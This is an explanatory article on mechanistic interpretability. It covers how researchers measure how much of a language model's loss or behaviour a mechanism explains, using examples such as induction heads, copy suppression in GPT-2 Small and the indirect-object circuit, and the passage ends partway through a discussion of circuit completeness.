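# Measuring how much of a language model's loss or behaviour one mechanism explains

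## What is measured when a mechanism is said to explain part of a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast it with behavioural study, which looks only at a network's inputs and outputs. Researchers have described what particular parts of language models do. For example, one part copies phrases that occurred earlier in the text, and a group of other parts picks the name that completes a sentence. Researchers usually attach a number to such a description, writing that it explains 77% of a part's effect, recovers 90% of the loss, or reproduces most of the model's performance on a task. These percentages have different denominators. To interpret one correctly, a reader needs to know something about how a language model is built, how researchers score it, and what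 they removed to get the figure.

### Prediction and loss

A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The network first outputs a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). Training adjusts the network so that it gives more probability to the token that actually followed.

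Loss measures how badly the prediction went. At one position in a text, the per-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

per-token loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

Loss is measured in nats. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, the loss on that token is 0; for a probability of one half it is 0.69 nats, and for 0.05 it is 3.0 nats. Without further qualification, "the loss" of a model means the average over many tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives typical values of 3.96 nats for OpenAI's early GPT-2, 2.88 for Google's Gemma-2-9B and 2.73 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Such figures are only roughly comparable, because different models split the same text into different tokens.

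Averaging the loss over tokens can hide large differences between them. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens at four positions probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001. The per-token losses are 0.11, 0.69, 3.00 and 6.91 nats. Their average is 2.68, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the last token. Some researchers therefore keep the per-token losses separate. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) compared models by recording each model's loss on each of the same 10,000 tokens, all taken from different texts.

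### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of the token at that position. The stream then passes through a series of layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Each head and MLP block reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

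Leaving aside a step that rescales the numbers before each reading, the stream at the end is a plain sum:

final stream = token representation + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

This sum makes it practical to credit a part with a share of the result, because each part contributes its own term, and an experimenter can delete or replace that term and let the rest of the model run. But the terms depend on one another. A head in layer 10 reads a stream that already contains the output of layers 1 to 9, so a change to an early term alters later ones.

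Attention heads move information from one position to another. At the current position a head computes a query, and at each position up to and including the current one it computes a key. The better a key matches the query, the more the head weights, or "attends to", that position. The head then carries over a transformed copy of what the stream holds there. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's choice of where to read is separable from its choice of what to carry over, and researchers can study each on its own. An MLP block uses thousands of neurons to apply the same nonlinear transformation at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. Barez and colleagues link these blocks to retrieving facts. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

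### How an induction head works

The best-known mechanism in language models concerns repetition. Elhage and colleagues found it in small models with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks, and named the heads that complete it induction heads. An example from Olsson and colleagues shows what it does. The text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and the model has to predict the next token. Treating every word as one token, the computation goes like this:

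1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it, and writes a record of the earlier token into the stream. At "sat", the stream now holds the current token, "sat", and also the fact that "cat" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from those records. The key at "sat" therefore represents "cat". At the end of the text the current token is the second "cat", and the query represents "cat" too. Query and key match, and the head attends from the second "cat" to "sat".
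3. The induction head copies the token it finds there into the stream at the second "cat". The logit for "sat" goes up.

The earlier head is essential because, without it, the keys would represent the tokens at their own positions. The query would then match the first "cat", one place too early, and the induction head would copy "cat". A single-layer model cannot contain this arrangement, because the induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

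The procedure does not depend on the particular words. Elhage and colleagues ran their model on a random string of tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. Olsson and colleagues used this kind of test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, makes B more likely after A when A was followed by B earlier. They also suspected that in larger models the same heads match tokens that are merely similar, such as a word and its translation.

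### Components, mechanisms and circuits

A component is a part of the network as built: an attention head, an MLP block or a neuron. The number of components depends on how finely one divides the network. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have 234 to 1,188 components when counted as heads and MLP blocks, or 229,376 to 350,208 when counted as MLP neurons.

A mechanism is a computation the model carries out, described by what it does and which components do it. Induction, for example, is a mechanism that the previous-token head and the induction head carry out together. It is a general mechanism, meaning that it acts across many kinds of text and many tasks, because repetition occurs in novels, program code and legal contracts.

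A task circuit is a set of connected components said to produce the model's behaviour on one defined task. The standard example is a circuit Wang and colleagues mapped in GPT-2 Small in 2023. Its task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually define the behaviour by a dataset of prompts that call for it, and count the circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset.

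A component can belong to both a task circuit and a general mechanism. A clear example is head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, which is in the eleventh layer because layers are numbered from 0. In Wang and colleagues' name-completion task, this head seemed counterproductive because it lowered the correct name's logit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined the head on ordinary web text and found a broader pattern. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again, and head 10.7 suppresses that prediction, which leaves more probability for "war". The head did the same in the name task, where earlier components predicted the correct name, "John", which was already in the sentence.

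### Removing a part

To find out what a component contributes, researchers ablate it. They replace its output with something uninformative, run the model again and compare. Three replacements are common:

- Zero ablation puts zeros in place of the component's output.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a dataset; the experiments in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averaged over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text.
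- Resampling ablation puts in the output that the same component produced on another text, drawn at random.

The choice of ablation method affects the result, partly because mean and resampling ablation leave in place any information that stays constant across the dataset (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024).

Ablation can remove a whole component or just part of one. A researcher who has described what a head does can replace everything in the head's output except what the description covers. If the description is good, the model should behave much as it did before.

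### Two questions behind one word

"This mechanism explains part of the model" can be an answer to either of two questions. One is how much the model relies on a component. Two runs settle it, one with the component ablated and one with the full model:

loss saved = loss(ablated) − loss(full)

The change in loss from removing a component is measured in nats. A positive change means that the model predicts worse without the component, while a negative change means that the component was making predictions worse on average.

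Loss saved is a net figure, so it can be small even for a component that strongly affects the model's predictions. A head that lowers the loss at one token and raises it by the same amount at the next saves nothing overall. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, researchers at Anthropic therefore give each connection in a one-layer model two scores, one for how much it changes the predictions and one for whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. They found a large connection that promotes the ending "utions" after the capital letters "IN". That ending never follows "IN" in the model's training text, so any effect the connection has is harmful.

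The other question takes the component's effect as given and concerns the quality of a description. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing such descriptions, starts from it: "how well does this interpretation explain the phenomenon being studied?" Answering it takes a third run, in which the researcher keeps only the part of the component's work that the description covers:

recovered fraction = (loss(ablated) − loss(mechanism kept)) / (loss(ablated) − loss(full))

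A value of 0 means keeping the described mechanism is no better than removing the whole component, and a value of 1 means it restores the full model's loss.

The same formula is widely used for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few, ideally interpretable, features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows a typical protocol, measuring the loss on 1,000 held-out passages three times: with the model untouched, with the residual stream at one layer set to zero, and with the stream at that layer replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes the formula equivalently as 1 minus the share of the gap that remains.

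The recovered fraction can be below 0% or above 100%. If the discarded part of a head makes predictions worse on balance, the trimmed model predicts better than the full one and the fraction exceeds 100%. If the described part makes predictions worse by itself, the fraction is negative. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* warns of both cases and calls its own version of the percentage "an arithmetic aid" for comparing losses.

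The measurement also depends on how much of the model is ablated. To test a description of one head, researchers leave all the other components running. To test a task circuit, they commonly ablate everything outside it, so the denominator becomes the gap between the full model and one with most of its parts disabled. Li and Subramani call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the circuit alone reproduces it. Loss saved is evidence about necessity, while the fraction a circuit recovers is evidence about sufficiency.

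### A worked example

In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3 nats on general text. A researcher studies one of its attention heads and describes what the head does.

| Run | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Full model | 3.000 |
| Head ablated | 3.010 |
| Only the described part of the head's work kept | 3.001 |

The head reduces the loss by 3.010 − 3.000 = 0.010 nats. The described mechanism reduces it by 3.010 − 3.001 = 0.009 nats, so the recovered fraction is 0.009 / 0.010, or 90%. The researcher can correctly report that the description explains 90% of the head, and a critic can correctly reply that 0.009 nats is 0.3% of the model's loss of 3 nats.

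Multiplying the recovered fraction by the loss saved gives the number of nats that the description accounts for. Ranking descriptions by this number can reverse their order by recovered fraction. If a second invented head saves 0.3 nats and its description recovers only 20% of that saving, the description accounts for 0.06 nats, more than six times as much as the good description of the minor head.

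The critic's denominator also has a weakness, because the 3 nats are the error the model still makes, while the head's contribution is part of the error the model has already removed. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. The full model has removed 7.8 of them, and the head's 0.01 is about 0.13% of that. Uniform guessing is only one possible baseline, and the percentage depends on which baseline is used.

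An average loss reduction of 0.01 nats also doesn't show where the head matters. The head might reduce the loss by 0.01 nats at every token, which nobody reading the output would notice, or by a full nat at one token in a hundred and not at all elsewhere. A one-nat reduction means the correct token became 2.7 times as likely.

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small is a similar, real case. McDougall and colleagues plot the loss under various ablations of the head on a scale from 3.03 to 3.044 nats, a range of less than half a percent of the model's loss. Half of the loss that the head saved came from the 5% of predictions it affected most. Yet their description of the head, copy suppression, is unusually complete. To test it, they kept the head's output only where it lowered the logit of the token it was attending to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They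 mean-ablated the rest and concluded that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect.

They did not use loss for that figure. They used KL divergence, which measures in nats how far one probability distribution over next tokens lies from another, here the altered model's from the full model's. The full model is at distance zero from itself, so the formula shrinks:

effect explained = 1 − KL(mechanism kept) / KL(ablated)

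The baseline in the denominator removes only the head's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later components. Using the same head, model and description as before, the team also computed the share from average loss, which gave 82%, and from the absolute change in loss at each token, which gave 45%. Much of the difference arises because tokens where the trimmed head does too well offset tokens where it does too badly in the average, while the token-by-token measure counts both as failures of the description.

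### Where researchers part ways

Researchers mostly agree on this arithmetic but disagree much more about which result should count. Some measure a mechanism by how much it reduces loss across all text, which puts every mechanism in a model on a common scale in nats. Researchers who study task circuits more often choose a behaviour first and ask how much of it the mechanism reproduces. Others object that dangerous behaviour may be so rare that the mechanism behind it barely affects any average, however much harm it could do. The most sceptical argue that interacting parts have no separate shares to measure. In *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), a study of models that fill in masked tokens, the drops in performance when two heads are removed one at a time can add up to more than the whole effect, because both removals disrupt the same copying step.

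## The view that a mechanism should be weighed by the loss it saves across all text

Training adjusts every weight in a language model to lower its average loss on a large body of text. Researchers who weigh a mechanism by the loss it saves across such text are therefore using the quantity that shaped the mechanism. They also have fewer choices to make than researchers who study a task, who write the prompts and decide which answers count as correct. In running text, the correct answer is the next token, and the text existed before anyone had a hypothesis about the model.

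Measuring a mechanism across all text also captures its mistakes. Elhage and colleagues describe a typical mistake in one-layer models. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The current token ("in" or "at") determines whether the head attends back to "keep", but what the head then promotes depends only on "keep". If we tested the head only on correct idioms, we would see its good predictions and miss the bad ones. An average over all text includes both kinds of prediction in the proportions in which they occur.

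The saving is measured in the same unit for every mechanism, and it adds up over a text. Even a small saving of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a passage of 1,000 tokens, so the model gives the passage about 22,000 times the probability it would have given it without the mechanism.

Narrow prompts can also make one mechanism look like several. Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the correct name's logit in the name-completion task. Using repeated random tokens, Olsson and colleagues found heads that do the reverse of induction, looking up what followed the current token last time and making it less likely. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several families of models on both tests. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores rose together, and they report that head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small ranked highest on both. Neither set of prompts includes the kind of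 text used in the other, so an account of the head built on either set alone would have missed what the two behaviours have in common.

### Subtracting losses token by token

To measure what a component saves, a researcher takes a sample of text and works through four steps:

1. Run the full model over the text and record the probability it gives, at each position, to the token that actually comes next.
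2. Ablate the component, run the model over the same text and record the same probabilities. The model reads the real text both times, never its own output, so the positions line up.
3. Subtract the losses at each position.
4. Average the differences, then study how they spread around the average.

In symbols, the third step is:

saving at one token = loss(ablated) − loss(full) = ln(probability from full model / probability from ablated model)

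If the full model gives the right token a probability of 0.20 and the ablated model gives it 0.18, the component reduces the loss on that token by 0.105 nats.

Running the full and ablated models on the same text makes small effects measurable. Suppose per-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats and removing a head raises the loss by 0.01 nats on average. A researcher who ran the full model on one sample and the ablated model on another would need about 700,000 tokens in each before the difference reached twice its standard error. If the per-token differences between the two models on the same text have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, 400 tokens are enough. Real text requires more tokens, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and a few large differences can dominate the average.

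A head's effect on individual tokens can differ greatly from its average effect. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. Most heads in the model's last three layers directly increase the loss on more than a quarter of tokens. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 increase it on the majority of tokens, but each lowers the loss on average because the decreases are larger than the increases.

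### Cutting off paths by depth

This procedure works for anything an experimenter can delete, but some of what a transformer computes has no output of its own to delete. A second-layer head may move information that a first-layer head has already moved from another position. The pair then behaves like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Zeroing either real head would remove the virtual head, but also whatever that real head does by itself.

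Their solution, term importance analysis, limits how many heads a piece of information can pass through on its way to the output. For a model with two layers of heads and no MLP blocks, the procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model normally and save every head's attention pattern, meaning the weights it puts on earlier positions.
2. Run it again and force the heads to use the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Only the current token's own representation reaches the end. Call the loss L0.
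3. Force the same patterns again, and this time add the outputs saved in run 2, which the heads computed from the bare token representations. Call the loss L1. Save the new outputs that the heads compute during this run.
4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in run 3. These include what second-layer heads pick up from first-layer heads, so the model is now complete. Call the loss L2.

The differences give each group of paths its marginal saving:

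saving from paths through one head = L0 − L1

saving from paths through two heads = L1 − L2

Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads, called virtual heads, reduced the loss only slightly in their two-layer model. Most of the heads' contribution came from paths through a single head, especially the second-layer heads. The direct path, which passes through no heads, can supply only bigram statistics (how often one token directly follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack"). Elhage and colleagues concluded that work on understanding such a model should start with the direct path and the individual heads and leave virtual heads for later. Measuring loss suits this kind of decision because it compares whole classes of computation before anyone has worked out what the computations in them do.

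An induction head in the second layer finds its target only because a previous-token head in the first layer has altered its keys. Every later run reuses the attention patterns saved from the normal run, which preserves this effect, so the analysis attributes the whole gain from induction to the second-layer head. Elhage and colleagues state explicitly that their result covers only the information heads pass along and does not cover heads' influence on where other heads attend. They also expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

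### Copy suppression across web text

Term importance analysis measures how much parts of a model matter without describing what they do. McDougall and colleagues tried to do both for head 10.7 on ordinary web text. They describe the head as performing copy suppression, which means that it lowers the logit of a token when earlier layers predict that the token will repeat. One of their examples begins "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess". The earlier layers predict "Adobe" again, but the head attends to the first "Adobe" and suppresses the repeat, which makes the correct token, "passwords", more probable.

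They looked for both the suppression and the attention in the head's weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how all the logits would change if the head attended to that token alone. In 84.7% of cases, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. The exceptions were mostly function words such as "of", "their" and "the". On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2% of the time.

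To test the attention step, the researchers gave the head a query representing a predicted token and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the predicted token itself. A query representing the token as already present in the text gave a much weaker match. The head therefore responds to what the model is about to predict, rather than simply matching repeated words.

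The team also sampled from the 5% of tokens on which the head had its largest effect. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions when the head read the stream, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. They found that 80% of the sampled cases qualified.

The test behind the 76.9% figure restricted both what the head writes and where it reads, and the team also tried each restriction separately. The head retained 81.1% of its effect when it could only lower the logit of the token it was attending to, and 95.2% when it could only read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly.

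Most of the shortfall therefore comes from what the head writes. Related words probably account for some of it. In 42% of the cases examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one. For example, the head attended to "prisons" but suppressed "prison" most. The restricted version of the head cannot do this, because it can suppress only the exact token it attends to.

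The team averaged each KL divergence over the text before dividing one by the other, so tokens where the head has a large effect count more toward the score. Copy suppression also describes the head best where the head is most active. When the team sorted the text into a hundred groups by how much ablating the head changed the predictions, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect in the top group.

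KL divergence can stay small even when the loss at a token changes a lot, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge. If ablating the head moves an unlikely but correct token from a probability of 0.001 to 0.002, the loss at that token changes by 0.69 nats, while the KL divergence can be less than 0.001. The restricted head leaves out most such cases by design, since it acts only on tokens that the model already considers likely. This helps explain why the description scores much lower, at 45%, when every token's change in loss counts, although it still reaches 73.3% on that measure in the group of tokens where the head matters most.

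A more serious doubt is whether the test is strict enough. When McDougall and colleagues put other heads from the last three layers under the same restrictions, many retained more than 50% of their own effect, although most heads copy tokens rather than suppress them. Head 10.7 scored higher than any of these, but its score is partly due to the test's leniency. In a stricter version, the team recomputed the head's attention using only how strongly the stream predicted each token, which recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. The evidence for what the head does is therefore stronger than the evidence for what makes it do so, and the team say they cannot explain exactly when, or how strongly, copy suppression occurs.

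### What 76.9% of a small effect amounts to

Removing head 10.7's direct effect on the output raises GPT-2 Small's loss by 0.0102 nats, from about 3.03, according to a chart by McDougall and colleagues. Removing its effect through later components raises the loss by 0.0016 nats. The first increase, which comes from the part of the head's effect they set out to explain, is about a third of one percent of the model's loss.

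The 76.9% is a share of KL divergence, so it cannot simply be multiplied by 0.0102. The 82% that the team obtained from average loss can, and it gives 0.0084 nats. On the scale that this view recommends, that is how much of GPT-2 Small one of the most thorough descriptions of a language model component accounts for. (A footnote in the same paper puts the head's direct effect above 0.05 nats, which does not agree with the chart. At 0.05 nats, the description would account for about 0.04, still under 1.5% of the loss.)

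The loss that head 10.7 saves can be compared with the effects of other changes to a model. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained models of three sizes on Wikipedia and reports losses of 2.63 nats at 160 million parameters, 2.43 at 420 million and 2.26 at 1.4 billion. The drop from the smallest to the middle model is about 20 times what head 10.7 saves, though on different text. McDougall and colleagues note that deleting the original token representation from GPT-2 Small's residual stream after the first MLP block lowers the loss from 3.047 to 3.044. This deletion has no obvious purpose, yet it changes the loss by about a third as much as removing the head does.

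The 76.9% figure can still be correct, but it doesn't measure progress towards explaining the model. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. If each head saved as much loss as head 10.7 and had an equally good description, and if the savings simply added up, the descriptions would together account for 1.2 of the about 7.8 nats by which the model improves on uniform guessing.

People who favour the loss measure can accept this calculation because it gives the kind of information they want from a measure.

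### How many predictions simple rules match

Since a single head accounts for so little, some researchers have tried to cover a model's behaviour on all text from the outside, by asking how many of its predictions follow simple rules. Nguyen used rules based on n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. Each rule looks at up to seven of the latest tokens and treats each one in one of three ways: it keeps the token, drops it, or lets any token stand in its place. After "the tired dog", one rule might search the training data for "the tired dog", another for "the dog", and another for "the", any word, "dog". The rule then predicts from what came next:

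probability of token t = times the pattern was followed by t / times the pattern was followed by anything

There are 378 distinct rules of this kind. At every position, Nguyen computed each rule's predictions, picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, and checked whether that rule and the model agreed on the most likely next token. One model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and the other on Wikipedia. For comparison, Nguyen tested a fixed rule called backoff, which always uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data.

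| Agreement on the likeliest next token | TinyStories, 160 million parameters | Wikipedia, 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and the best of 378 rules | 79% | 68% |
| Model and the fixed backoff rule | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Model and the actual text | 69.6% | 54.9% |

The best rule agrees with the model more often than the model agrees with the text, but Nguyen chose that rule separately at each position, after seeing the model's answer. Specifying which of the 378 rules was chosen can take up to ln 378, or 5.9 nats, while the model's loss on the stories is only about 1.1 nats per token. Nguyen points out that a set of crude rules, one for each token in the vocabulary, would always agree with any model. Nguyen therefore also measured the distance between the full sets of probabilities, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. On the stories, the best rule was at an average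 distance of 0.27 from the model and the backoff rule at 0.47. The larger set of rules thus describes the model's predictions better, though not closely.

Nguyen calls the result a description, not an explanation, because it doesn't predict which rule will fit next. The backoff figures are a fairer estimate of what a rule fixed in advance can achieve. Nguyen also trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders. The predictions on which the copies agreed were usually ones that some rule matched well, which gives one clue to where the rules work.

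Agreement on the most likely token counts every position equally, so it also doesn't measure a share of loss. Much of a model's loss comes from the few tokens it predicts worst. A rule that matches the model on easy tokens can therefore cover most positions and still leave most of the loss unexplained.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, come closer to per-token loss. They tried to predict the log probability that a model gave to single-token words in natural sentences, which is the per-token loss with the opposite sign. Their predictors were the word's overall frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the words around it. They fitted a separate linear regression for each of 1,418 saved models, including snapshots from many points in training,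 with sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

These three quantities explain the most variance early in training, when a model's predictions follow little more than word frequency. At that peak they explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit then fell sharply, especially in the largest models, although it never went below 50% again. During this decline, the largest models were overtaking the small ones on standard benchmarks. So the simple account works best for models that have learned least, and what it leaves out in a large trained model probably includes much of what makes the model useful.

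The regression also differs from the recovered fraction in that it measures how well the three quantities predict which words will have a high or low loss. It involves no ablation, so it does not show that the model computes any of these quantities.

### Larger models and whole-model replacements

The studies disagree about how coverage by rules changes with model size. In Nguyen's experiments it hardly changed. On Wikipedia, the best rule agreed with the smallest model on 63.8% of tokens and with the largest on 65.0%, under a slightly different way of choosing the rule. The loss fell by 0.37 nats between the two models. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models rely less on plain word frequency and more on five-word sequences. By contrast, *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the rank correlation between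 five-word statistics and the model's probabilities fell from 0.57 in a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 in one with 2.8 billion.

That last result comes from cloze sentences, which psychologists write so that people can fill in a missing word, and its statistics come from Wikipedia. Michaelov and colleagues used ordinary web sentences and counted sequences in the models' own training data. Their results barely changed when they took the counts from another corpus, so the disagreement is more likely to come from the type of sentence than from where the sequences were counted. If so, it supports using broad text, because a special set of sentences reversed the apparent trend.

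*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) connects such rules to parts of the network by identifying small sets of a model's parameters that reproduce predictions based only on the current token. On 1.2 million held-out tokens, removing these parameters raised the loss about as much as removing a slightly larger set chosen for its importance to the model's predictions overall, and sometimes more. Removing a random set of the same size had almost no effect. Without its bigram subnetwork, a model produced incoherent text that repeated one common token. These results are strong evidence that the models depend on these parameters, but weaker evidence that bigram prediction explains the whole loss, because later computations also need the representations that the same parameters help to build.

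McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads in Meta's Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but each head had a much smaller effect than in GPT-2 Small. They suggest that models with more heads spread the same behaviour over more of them. If they are right, each head will save less loss as models grow, and researchers will have to describe groups of heads together to account for a sizeable number of nats.

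In 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* described a more ambitious approach, which replaces all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a trained substitute built from features that people can more easily interpret. According to Knowledge Atlas' reading notes on that work, also titled *Circuit Tracing*, the largest substitute picked the same most likely token as the original model on 50% of prompts. Nguyen's 68% and 79% are higher, but the substitute is fixed in advance, like the backoff rule, and computes its predictions inside the network. The researchers use it mainly to trace how a model handles particular prompts, so even here the whole-text figure is more a check on the tool than the explanation itself.

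All of these models are small compared with the leading systems of 2026. Nguyen doubts that rules about literal tokens could describe how those systems respond to a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. Nguyen speculates that rules over categories of words might describe more, but does not test any.

### What a mechanism is for

The loss measure gives a saving for every token as well as an average, so its defenders have a reply to critics who object that an average cannot show what a mechanism does. For example, if half of head 10.7's net saving falls on 5% of tokens, the saving on those tokens is about 0.10 nats per token, ten times the overall average. Most of the cases that McDougall and colleagues sampled from those tokens in their study of the head were copy suppression, which the head's average effect on loss could not have shown.

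This answers much of the objection. A researcher still has to judge what the pattern is and what counts as an instance of it, but does so using cases that the measurement selected. Someone who starts with a task has to guess where the head matters before seeing any evidence.

The reply is less convincing when the function concerns many predictions together. McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small is overconfident on balance, meaning that its predictions come true less often than their probabilities imply. Without head 10.7's direct effect, the model becomes underconfident, so the head may exist to moderate its confidence. But the head may equally exist to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or to offset a side effect of GPT-2 Small's design, which uses the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to predict them. All three accounts are compatible with the same reductions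 in loss at the same tokens. McDougall and colleagues propose to decide between them by examining the model during training, to see what else was developing when the head's role emerged.

The claim that the researcher does not choose the text is also only partly true. McDougall and colleagues measured head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. Nguyen's coverage figure is 11 points lower on Wikipedia than on children's stories, although the two figures also come from different models. Companies also train their chat assistants further after pretraining, and people's conversations with them are unlike a random sample of the web.

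A mechanism's average saving on any such sample also depends on how much of the sample is text where the mechanism helps. Suppose a mechanism saves 1 nat per token on legal contracts and nothing anywhere else, and contracts make up 0.1% of the sample. Its average saving is 0.001 nats, a tenth of head 10.7's. On a sample of contracts alone, it would save about a hundred times as much as head 10.7 does on web text. A mechanism behind some rare and dangerous behaviour could score even lower.

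## The view that a mechanism should be weighed by how much of a chosen behaviour it reproduces

Under the loss measure, a mechanism's score depends on how often the text calls for it, which researchers who start from a behaviour see as a fault. They want to know how a model closes a quotation, adds two numbers or refuses a request, however rare those behaviours are. So they choose a behaviour, collect prompts that call for it, and treat the model's performance on those prompts as the total that a circuit has to explain.

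A well-chosen task also allows a better-controlled experiment. In running text, the next token depends on grammar, topic, style and facts, and a change in loss could come from any of them. A task can have a single right answer, and a researcher can pair each prompt with an almost identical one that lacks the clue to that answer. If the model behaves differently on the two prompts, the clue is the likely reason.

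### A right answer and a matched contrast

The best-known task of this kind is indirect object identification, a name-completion task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied it in GPT-2 Small with sentences they generated by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject.

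The model's score was its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

For contrast, they filled the same templates with three different names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". These sentences are grammatical, but no name occurs twice, so nothing marks one name as the answer. To mean-ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average output over these sentences, computed separately for each template. Averaging over the original sentences would have removed too little, because one name occurs twice in all of them and the average would have kept that information.

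The contrast partly determines what the task is. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, that if the contrast prompt swaps a name for a random one, the experiment measures how the model prefers the indirect object to a random name, not how it produces the indirect object at all. The scoring rule has a similar effect. GPT-2 Small succeeds on 99.3% of sentences when it only has to prefer the right name to the wrong one. It succeeds on 92% in Mueller and colleagues' test, where it has to generate the answer, and on 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The sentences also differ, so the scoring is probably not the only reason for the differences in success rate.

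To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced what one head sends along one path with what it sends on the contrast sentence, and checked how far the logit difference fell. Having found the heads that act on the output directly, they repeated the procedure to find the heads that those depend on. The main steps they found are these:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads, fed by previous-token heads, supply the same information by another route.
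2. At the end of the sentence, a second group of heads picks up that record and alters the queries of the heads in step 3, so that they attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it, which raises its logit.

The circuit has 26 heads. Some of them, including head 10.7, lower the correct name's logit. Eight others are backup name movers, most of which do little copying until an experimenter removes the regular name movers.

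### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. All of them use F, the average logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside a given set of heads. Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model:

faithfulness gap = |F(model) − F(circuit)|

The 26 heads alone produced a logit difference of about 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of it. This percentage is measured from a logit difference of zero, which means no preference between the names. The test also left every MLP block running. Removing all the MLP blocks after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the heads reached 87% with a large unexplained part of the model still running.

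A faithful circuit can still be a poor account of the model. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which would be enough. A researcher who finds one route has a perfectly faithful circuit and has missed half of what the model does. The second criterion, completeness, is designed to catch this. It requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when the experimenter removes the same heads, K, from both:

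incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

When K is removed from both the circuit and the full model, the difference between their performance should be small for every choice of K inside the circuit. In the example, removing the known route stops the circuit from producing the behaviour, but the model still produces it through the other route, so the difference is large.

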